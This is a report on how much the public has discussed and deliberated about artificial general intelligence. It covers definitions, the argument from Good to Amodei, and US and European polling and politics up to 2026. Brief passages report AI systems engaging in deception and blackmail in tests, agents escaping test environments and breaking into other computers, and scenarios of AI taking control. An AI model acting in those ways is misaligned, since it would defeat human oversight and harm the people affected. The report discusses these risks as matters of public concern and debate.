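# Public deliberation about artificial general intelligence and why its risks received little broad discussion

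## Artificial general intelligence, its stakes and the meaning of public deliberation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most mental tasks at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models) are working towards one or both. Many of the people building these systems say that success could rid the world of most disease but could also end in catastrophe.

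Public deliberation is discussion in which ordinary people weigh evidence and opposing arguments to reach a judgment on a public choice. Whether to build AGI looks like a public choice, since nobody could opt out of the results. Yet for decades few people besides some mathematicians, philosophers and programmers discussed the subject. When Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book published in 2008, he could find no major works on the topic to cite. Many more people have joined the discussion since then, but people still disagree about how broad it has become, why it stayed narrow for so long, and who should make the final decision.

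### What counts as AGI

The definition above is one of several, and a system can meet one but not another. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal (2024) set the threshold at the level of the median human across every cognitive function that people now perform. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set it at the level of a human expert for almost any cognitive task that needs no physical action. These levels are far apart, since the median human can't read a chest X-ray or draft a merger contract.

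*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems on ten abilities drawn from the model of human cognition that psychologists have tested most. The AI takes versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, so a system that is perfect at nine but scores zero on the tenth gets 90% and falls short of AGI. The models that researchers scored in 2025 were strong on knowledge but very weak on some basic abilities, especially long-term memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such models fail this definition however well they perform elsewhere. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework (2023), which Google researchers take up again in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), treats both capability and generality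 as matters of degree instead of setting a single pass mark.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work unsupervised on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". As this report uses the terms, powerful AI is well above AGI and close to superintelligence.

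In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei recalled that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. As of late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone who defines AGI as median performance at desk work may well say that it has arrived, while someone who requires the full range of an educated adult's abilities will first want evidence that the weaknesses of 2025 are gone.

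### Why it could go very well or very badly

The argument that thinking machines could take control is older than the AI industry. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that such machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (reprinted in Luke Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the latent intelligence of a human baby would then be largely a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. Engineers could educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected explosive scientific progress at that point, with major medical advances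 every month. He also expected unemployment, as well as overpopulation because disease would be gone. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) took this argument as the starting point for a philosophical analysis. In a sentence that Gizmodo printed in full, Good called the machine the last invention that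 people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later writing on the subject is about that condition.

Put together from Good, Yudkowsky, Bengio and Amodei, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence is the main source of humanity's power over the world.
2. People can build machines that have as much of it as humans do, or more.
3. Such machines can do research, including research on better machines, so progress may speed up once they exist.
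4. Whoever or whatever directs that much ability can do enormous good with it, or enormous harm.
5. Nobody yet has a reliable way to secure the good and prevent the harm.

If all five hold, AGI could transform life in either direction, and the direction depends in part on what people do before it arrives.

Yudkowsky thinks the word "intelligence" should call to mind the difference between humans and mice, rather than Einstein. Many people at first think the claim about intelligence is wrong because clever people so often lose to rich or armed ones, but in his view this is the wrong comparison. Human intelligence produced guns, and the social skills that make a good company director also depend on the human brain.

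A sceptic can answer that guns and money came from thousands of years of trade, institutions and copied technique, and that a lone human in a forest isn't powerful. This is a fair objection to the idea of one brilliant, isolated machine, but it is weaker against Amodei's scenario, in which millions of copies work together and start with knowledge of much of the written record.

Early forecasts of when people would build such machines were poor. In 1962 Good guessed that they would arrive in 1978. In a later passage, reproduced on the website organism.earth, he still thought it more likely than not that they would arrive within the twentieth century. People who doubt today's forecasts can fairly cite these errors. But forecasters have lately erred in the other direction. Bengio admits that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, himself included, expected its abilities to be decades away. He also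 answers the objection that AI only predicts the next word or lacks true intelligence. He argues, with support from the record of 2026, that a system's danger depends on which problems it can solve, and that solving them in an alien way makes it no safer.

The speed-up is the most contested step. Bengio's version starts with a trained system that equals the best human AI researchers. The company that owns it could run hundreds of thousands of copies without pause, and might get from AGI to superintelligence within months. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on its successors. He thought AI might be only a year or two away from building its next generation by itself.

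Whether that amounts to an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. If the first new generation takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, any number of generations would fit within two years. If each generation instead takes a tenth longer than the last because the easy ideas have gone, the fifth takes nearly eighteen months and there is no explosion. Real research would follow neither pattern exactly, and nobody can derive its actual pattern from first principles.

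The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. It isn't obvious what "orders of magnitude" measures here. Massimo Pigliucci made a similar complaint in a piece for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, saying that Chalmers argued from "AI" to "AI+" to "AI++" without defining any of them. Even Amodei rejects the idea that the world would change within days, because biology limits how fast experiments on cells can run, some data don't exist yet, some systems are chaotic, and people won't drop their laws and habits overnight.

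The rest of the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A country of geniuses that took thirty years to assemble would still change nearly everything. An explosion would, however, leave the public less time to deliberate.

Amodei's case for the benefits of such machines rests mostly on biology. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew in the 1980s of the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took another twenty-five years to realize they could edit genes with it. If a lack of intelligence caused such delays, much more intelligence should shorten them. Amodei guesses that discoveries would come ten times as fast, producing 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He expects medicine to prevent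 or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He says that he has no rigorous method behind the list and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

The second essay starts from the same country of geniuses and considers it as a national security adviser might. It supposes that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. They might have aims of their own. If they obey instead, a terrorist might use some of them. Amodei's main worry about such misuse is that a chatbot could guide a person of average skill through making a biological weapon over weeks or months. He concedes that most disturbed loners would lack the patience, but calls this flimsy protection.

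A government or a company might also use the geniuses to seize power. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Machines that never refuse would remove that check. Amodei counts AI companies, presumably including his own, among those to watch. Even if nobody misuses the technology, it could cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth. Amodei sells this technology, which is a reason to treat his promises, and perhaps his warnings, with caution, since both make the product seem powerful.

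The claim that nobody can yet guarantee the outcome challenges confident predictions of both benefit and disaster. Yudkowsky illustrates this with someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the superintelligence would also want to bake them. Optimists and pessimists make the same mistake when they go from "AI could cure disease" or "AI could wipe us out" to "AI will". Yudkowsky thinks possible minds vary so enormously that general predictions about what "AIs" want are worth little. The task is to build a particular mind whose effects somebody has good grounds to call beneficial.

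Bengio says flatly that nobody knows how to do this. Amodei is less pessimistic. He thinks it is a mistake to derive disaster from first principles, but equally a mistake to assume that AI, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has nowhere for bad impulses to come from. He writes that developers grow these systems more than they build them, and that the systems have already engaged in deception and blackmail in tests. He therefore considers loss of control a real risk, but doesn't think theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable. In the most extreme case, it is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

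Sceptics can reject the argument at different steps, with different consequences. Those who deny that machines can reach human level dismiss the whole matter. Denying that intelligence is so powerful means giving up the cures along with the catastrophes, a symmetry that Yudkowsky stressed and put into his title. Rejecting only an intelligence explosion leaves the stakes the same but allows more time. Even if engineers solve the control problem, a large part of the danger remains, because an obedient machine obeys whoever owns it. Bengio notes that, conversely, the technical problem would lose much of its urgency if every company and country could agree to hold back from risky experiments. Even the most technical version of the argument therefore raises political questions.

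### Attention, opinion, deliberation and decision

The complaint that the public never discussed AGI can mean at least four things, which are easier to tell apart in an example that doesn't provoke strong feelings about computers. Suppose an electricity company wants to dam the river above a town of eight thousand people.

Attention is how much people notice the plan and talk about it. The local paper may run the plan on its front page for a month or mention it once among the planning notices. A researcher can count the articles without learning what readers think.

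Opinion is what people say when someone asks them. A pollster rings 500 residents and finds that 60% favour the dam. Some of them first heard of it from the pollster, and others have a view but hardly care. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. An issue can draw large majorities in every survey without changing any votes. A woman who dislikes the dam may still vote for the councillor who backs it, because he has promised to keep the school open. Pollsters often measure salience by asking an open question, such as what is the most important problem facing the town, and seeing whether anyone mentions the dam.

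Deliberation requires more of people. Residents would have to find out which fields would be flooded and how much the electricity would save them, hear from the farmers as well as the company's engineer, argue about it, and reach a judgment they could defend to a neighbour. Most people don't have time for this, but there are two standard ways to arrange it for a few of them.

One form of public deliberation is the mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to reflect a population, who study a question and report on it. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public. Organisers invite people at random, then draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education, and sometimes in starting opinion. The members read briefing papers, question experts and advocates from opposing sides, and talk in small groups with a facilitator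 who keeps the loudest members from dominating. They draft recommendations and vote on them over several days or weekends.

The other is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample twice, before and after its members read balanced material and discuss it. The members fill in the second questionnaire privately and don't have to agree on anything. If support for the dam starts at 60% and ends at 45%, the second figure is an estimate of what support would be if the whole town had read and discussed the same material. Careful organisers also survey a separate sample that doesn't take part, in case news changes opinion across the town in the meantime.

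Both methods have the same weaknesses. People who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline it, and whoever writes the briefing papers has considerable influence over the discussion. In a group of 100, chance alone can easily make the split of opinion differ from the town's by five percentage points, and occasionally by ten. Neither method shows what the public currently thinks, since a town can still favour a dam that its own assembly rejected.

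The final decision may belong to the council, a ministry in the capital, or the company itself, if it already owns the valley and needs no permission. The power to decide can be separate from public attention and deliberation. The whole town might be discussing the project while the ministry approves it. An assembly might deliberate well and send its report to people who have no duty to read it. The council might also reject the project with nobody in the public gallery, in which case the town has chosen, through its representatives, with almost no attention and no deliberation outside the chamber.

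Lazar and Pascal wrote in 2024 that the choice about AGI lay with a few people at even fewer companies. They credited some of those companies with sincere efforts to consult the public, but distinguished democratic inputs from democratic control. Whoever accepts inputs has already set the agenda and decided where inputs are welcome. Likewise, the dam company might invite a hundred residents to choose the route of the footpath around the reservoir, and follow their advice exactly, without asking whether they want a reservoir.

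## How much the public has discussed AGI, from 2014 to 2026

Complaints that people are ignoring AGI go back at least to 2014. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, tied to the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. They thought that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would just reply "OK, call us when you get here", but people were more or less doing that with AI.

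Their evidence was that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes, four of which they named, was doing serious research on the risks. The article mentions the general public only as cinema-goers who might be tempted to scoff. The 2014 complaint was therefore mostly about scientists and their funders, though people now tend to remember it as being about public silence.

One of the four institutes was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found. It organised an open letter in 2023, commissioned a poll in 2025 and hosted a rally in 2026. The institute has organised much of the public discussion of AGI, which matters when judging how much of that discussion was spontaneous.

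### What Americans thought in 2018

The best early evidence about ordinary people comes from YouGov's June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. Each respondent considered five of fifteen possible global disasters and judged how likely each was within ten years and how much harm it would do.

On average, respondents gave "harmful consequences of AI" a 45% chance, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest on the list. Natural disasters got 69%. In *Appendix C* to the same survey, AI has a mean harm score of 2.29, where 2 is moderate and 3 is severe. Only the failure to address climate change scored lower, at 2.25, but with about 600 people rating each risk, a gap that small means very little.

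Only the ranking of the disasters is informative, so the 45% chance of disaster within a decade doesn't show that respondents were worried. Their answers implied that about eight of the fifteen disasters would happen by 2028, and Zhang and Dafoe suspected that many people had simply picked the middle option.

Zhang and Dafoe offered two readings of this result. Either the average American didn't regard AI as a serious danger, or people may have worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to come more than ten years later. In support of the second reading, 12% of the same respondents thought "high-level machine intelligence" would be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction, and another 22% thought it would be bad on balance. The survey defined the term as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is close to AGI. But the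 median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Someone who holds both views must expect the machines to arrive within ten years and the harm to come after that. That is coherent, but it seems unlikely that many respondents had worked it out.

A simpler explanation is that most respondents had never thought about AGI. When Zhang and Dafoe asked which products use AI, most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix's recommendations. In the same survey, 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence, 27% opposed it and 42% took no side. The claim that the public hardly discussed AGI therefore holds up well for 2018.

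### From the open letters to Sanders's complaint

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AGI was on front pages. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

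Two months later, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the same sentence for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 70% agreed with it. The Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 students about it in 2024, and only about 40% agreed. It is easy to agree with a ready-made sentence that mentions nuclear war, so the 70% shows that most voters had no objection to the idea, but not that they had been thinking about it.

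People put AI lower when asked to compare threats. In an earlier YouGov poll, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and the same share were concerned about world war. Just over half were concerned about a pandemic or climate change. AI came fifth of nine causes, a little ahead of an act of God. One person in ten was concerned about all nine, including an alien invasion, so some of the recorded concern about AI probably comes from people who are concerned about every threat they are asked about.

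Over the next two years, opinion moved slowly and in more than one direction. Fox News found in late 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, only seven points more than two years before. Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026. These findings are compatible if people found AI both more useful and more worrying as they got to know it. Worldwide, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and anxiety also rose.

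Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, still thought AI was being neglected. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published in *The Guardian* on 2 December 2025, he wrote that AI was getting "far too little discussion in Congress, the media and within the general population". He listed many neglected questions, including who is in charge and what happens to jobs, democracy, friendship, the environment and war, and ended with the possibility that AI could escape human control. So Sanders was complaining about the neglect of AI in general, of which AGI was one part.

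Taken literally, the complaint was already out of date. Six weeks earlier the Future of Life Institute had launched its Superintelligence Statement, a petition to ban superintelligence until certain conditions were met. Sanders himself mentioned towns across the country that were fighting data centres. But "too little" depends on how much discussion a subject deserves, and anyone who believes, as he does, that machines might replace humans in control of the planet will find almost any ordinary amount too small. He also said in a speech at Stanford University that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed and scale of what was coming, according to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* in *The Guardian*.

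### The turn of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the big American AI labs signed a letter calling for international coordination to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that year that some of their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other computer systems. Employees were now giving warnings that had earlier come from outside critics or from executives who kept building the technology, and they could cite these incidents.

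September was even busier. On the 3rd, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest and accused the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). A few days later, Amodei published a long essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call.

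President Trump responded on 14 September. He wrote on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Presidents rarely deny claims that nobody is discussing, so Trump's post suggests that the risk of human extinction from AI had become an issue in national politics.

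The next day nearly 300 people attended the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Trump's White House, spoke directly after Sanders. Other speakers included actors, clergy and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The speakers wanted stronger safeguards, but Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, noted that they didn't agree on which ones. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and, as NPR reported, expel Chinese nationals from the labs.

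Sanders's complaint had also changed. In December he had said that the public was not discussing AI, but now he said that "the public has had virtually no input into the AI revolution". By September 2026 the second complaint was much easier to defend than the first.

The argument spread to Europe within days. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, politicians should be too. Campaigners from the protest group PauseAI gathered outside the Parliament on 21 September. The French developer Mistral disagreed and, according to Clubic, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting the recent incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition.

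*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, sets out the three main parts of their bill. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had made safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. At the Assembly, Sanders promised to introduce it the following week. Trump held a summit with AI leaders in late September, but as of 30 October Congress had passed neither this bill nor any other federal law on AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The bill that House leaders had scheduled for a vote in the week of the Assembly was meant to protect households from higher electricity prices near data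 centres.

### What people told pollsters

Pollsters mostly ask about what is in the news, so the number of polls on a subject is a rough gauge of attention to it. Surveys about AGI were still rare in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute believed it was the first large public survey of American attitudes to AGI and superintelligence, though that overlooks the 2018 questions on high-level machine intelligence. In September 2026, four separate organisations polled Americans about superintelligence or about AI as a danger to humanity.

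Politico commissioned the first of these polls from the British firm Public First. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of Americans called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. News reports rounded the 63% total up to "about two-thirds". Later the same week, YouGov polled Americans for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At about the same time, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked registered voters about superintelligence, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In early October,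 the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

All of them also asked, in one way or another, about the pace of development.

| Poll | When and whom | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
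| Politico and Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause, or should it continue for the sake of the benefits? | 48% pause; 31% continue |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | What should happen to the pace of AI development? | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Which of four courses should US AI companies take? | 30% stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
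| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Late September 2026; 1,000 registered US voters | Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligence? | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026; US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

Americans were not unusual in this. Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to a Ukrainian summary, irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 55% to 65% of people, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A pause was supported by 45% to 51%, while 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. On average, 12% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. All six are rich Western countries, and Stanford HAI's worldwide figures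 are a reason not to generalize from them to the whole world.

The polls don't suggest that the letters, speeches and incidents of 2026 did much to turn the public against AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% already said this in February, almost the same as the 64% in AP-NORC's October poll. If anything, the comparison understates February's concern relative to October's, because Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. If Pew's undecided respondents had split in the same way as the rest, 75% would have said "too quickly" in February.

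Quinnipiac found a similar pattern when it repeated a question. In its March poll, which Sanders cites in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, 55% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good. In September, after Amodei's essay and Trump's reply, 53% did.

Feelings about AI may have intensified more than opinions did. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Fear of extinction probably grew too, though nobody knows by how much. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac that future AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, but that is a much easier claim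 to agree with.

Much of the worry is also about people misusing AI rather than AGI escaping control. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity was the greater concern, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many people apparently consider these executives sincere but untrustworthy, which seems reasonable if they keep building a product they say might kill everyone.

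### Concern and salience

If 17% of Americans really thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, one would expect at least those people to base their votes almost entirely on it. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in October how important each of sixteen issues was to their vote in the congressional elections. AI ranked 11th, between gun policy and the size of the federal government, with 44% calling it very important. The economy ranked first, with 84%.

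Even 44% overstates how much AI mattered, because voters could call as many issues very important as they liked. Pew's percentages add up to an average of about eight out of sixteen issues per voter, and an issue that is one of eight priorities probably has little influence on how someone votes. Pew also included AI in the list it showed voters, so the survey can't show how many would have thought of it without prompting. However, AI ranked above climate policy, which American parties have fought over for decades.

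Among voters who backed Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. The AP-NORC poll found a similar gap, with about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast. Although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, few Americans, whatever their politics, thought that either party had an advantage in handling it, so a voter who cared a great deal about AGI had no obvious way to express that by voting.

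AP-NORC also found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, nearly twice Pew's 44%. The results differ because AP-NORC asked about this alongside only other goals for AI policy, whereas Pew asked about AI alongside the price of groceries. Both figures are valid, but only Pew's is of much use for understanding elections.

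One large survey found more concern about AI. In June 2026 Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in fifteen countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. Pew's voters, by contrast, ranked immigration well above AI. Some of this difference must come from the different countries surveyed, but the time frame probably matters too. People may well expect AI to be a huge problem by 2031 and still vote in 2026 on more immediate concerns, such as heating bills.

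Concern might also fail to turn into political pressure because people who have thought about the subject see nothing they can do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that he worried self-driving trucks would take his job, and he brought up the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

### Data centres as the local form of the issue

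People see a way to act on data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that train and run AI. A data centre needs land, water, electricity and usually a permit, so its neighbours can object at a planning hearing, but there is no such hearing on whether to build AGI. According to Sanders's December article, even a fairly small data centre can use more electricity than 80,000 homes, and the one OpenAI and Oracle were building in Abilene, Texas, would use as much as 750,000 homes.

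Concern about data centres does carry political weight. In the October survey, Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres in their area, and 8% liked them. Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their own community. Sanders had introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on building data centres, which he promoted in *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*.

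It is hard to tell how far these fights are about AI rather than noise and electricity bills. A poll in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides some evidence. When 1,007 likely voters were asked to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules on AI, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules.

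None of those rules would change how much noise a data centre makes or how much water it uses. So up to a third of the support for a ban seems to have come from people who objected to what the computers would be doing. The share may be smaller, because the second option also promised job protections, such as retraining, and because any option sounds better with safeguards attached. The other two-thirds of the support may have had little to do with AGI.

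### How questions and sponsors move the answers

The same survey shows how easily a sponsor could get the headline it wanted by choosing which options to compare. When asked about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose it over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. The same people answered both questions within the same two days in June. A campaigner could truthfully announce that nearly two-thirds of voters want to ban more powerful AI, and a lobbyist that only a fifth do. The institute thinks people were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were demanding a ban, which fits both figures.

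Wording mattered less when the question was whether there should be oversight at all. A majority supported it in all eight versions of the question, from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The higher figures in the report, such as the 86% who want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, come from questions that asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. Survey researchers have long known that many respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and few people would probably oppose an off switch anyway.

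Offering a middle option can also change poll results greatly. When Politico asked Americans to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac included slowing down as an option, and 47% chose it, while only 30% wanted to stop. Some of Politico's 48% probably wanted to slow down and chose the closest option. In France, Clubic reports that 48% wanted a pause, but when asked about international competition, only 43% would accept France falling behind in exchange for safer AI, and 40% would not.

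Survey answers may also depend on what respondents think they are being asked about. Within three weeks in the autumn of 2025, two surveys gave seemingly opposite pictures of American opinion. The Future of Life Institute first explained the terms "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI" to its respondents, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Two days after that survey closed, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison began questioning 2,519 adults. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% supported research involving AI, 45% expected AI to make life better for the average person, and 35% expected it to make life worse. Only about a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits.

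The Wisconsin researchers described AI as the technology behind self-driving cars, photo applications, film recommendations and medical research. People can consistently like that technology and fear a superhuman machine, so a reader who saw only one of the surveys would get a badly lopsided idea of what Americans think about "AI".

The poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which could have influenced the results without any dishonesty. Its pollster, Bryson Gillette, used text messages and an online panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which covers only random sampling error. The 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is safe, and most AI executives would say they belong to the second group. The institute reports the two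 groups separately for expert-level AI, where 17% said never and 40% said not until it is proven safe and controllable.

Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again in September 2026, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It found 58% opposed, though the share might have been lower if the definition had mentioned curing cancer instead of persuasion. Opposition has very likely grown since 2018, when 27% opposed high-level machine intelligence. The definitions differ, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 31-point gap.

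Results for smaller groups deserve even less trust, and polls disagree about whether older or younger people worry more about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, and in the Wisconsin survey the youngest adults were the most likely to see AI as a serious risk to society. The questions may have measured different feelings, or the institute's opt-in online panel may have attracted unusually optimistic young people.

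### Opinion without deliberation

Even a perfectly worded poll would not show whether people had deliberated. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents about fifteen global risks, an arms race with China, the trustworthiness of more than a dozen institutions and when human-level machines would arrive. Half the respondents finished the questionnaire in 13 minutes or less, which is enough time to report their feelings but not to weigh arguments.

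Poll respondents can also endorse several goals without deciding what to give up. In the AP-NORC survey most adults said it was highly important for AI policy to protect workers, limit environmental harm and help the economy grow, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Some questions do include a trade-off. In Quinnipiac's poll 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". But respondents were given no estimate of how long the delay would be or what people would lose by it, and they heard no opposing arguments. Deliberative polls come closer to testing considered judgment.

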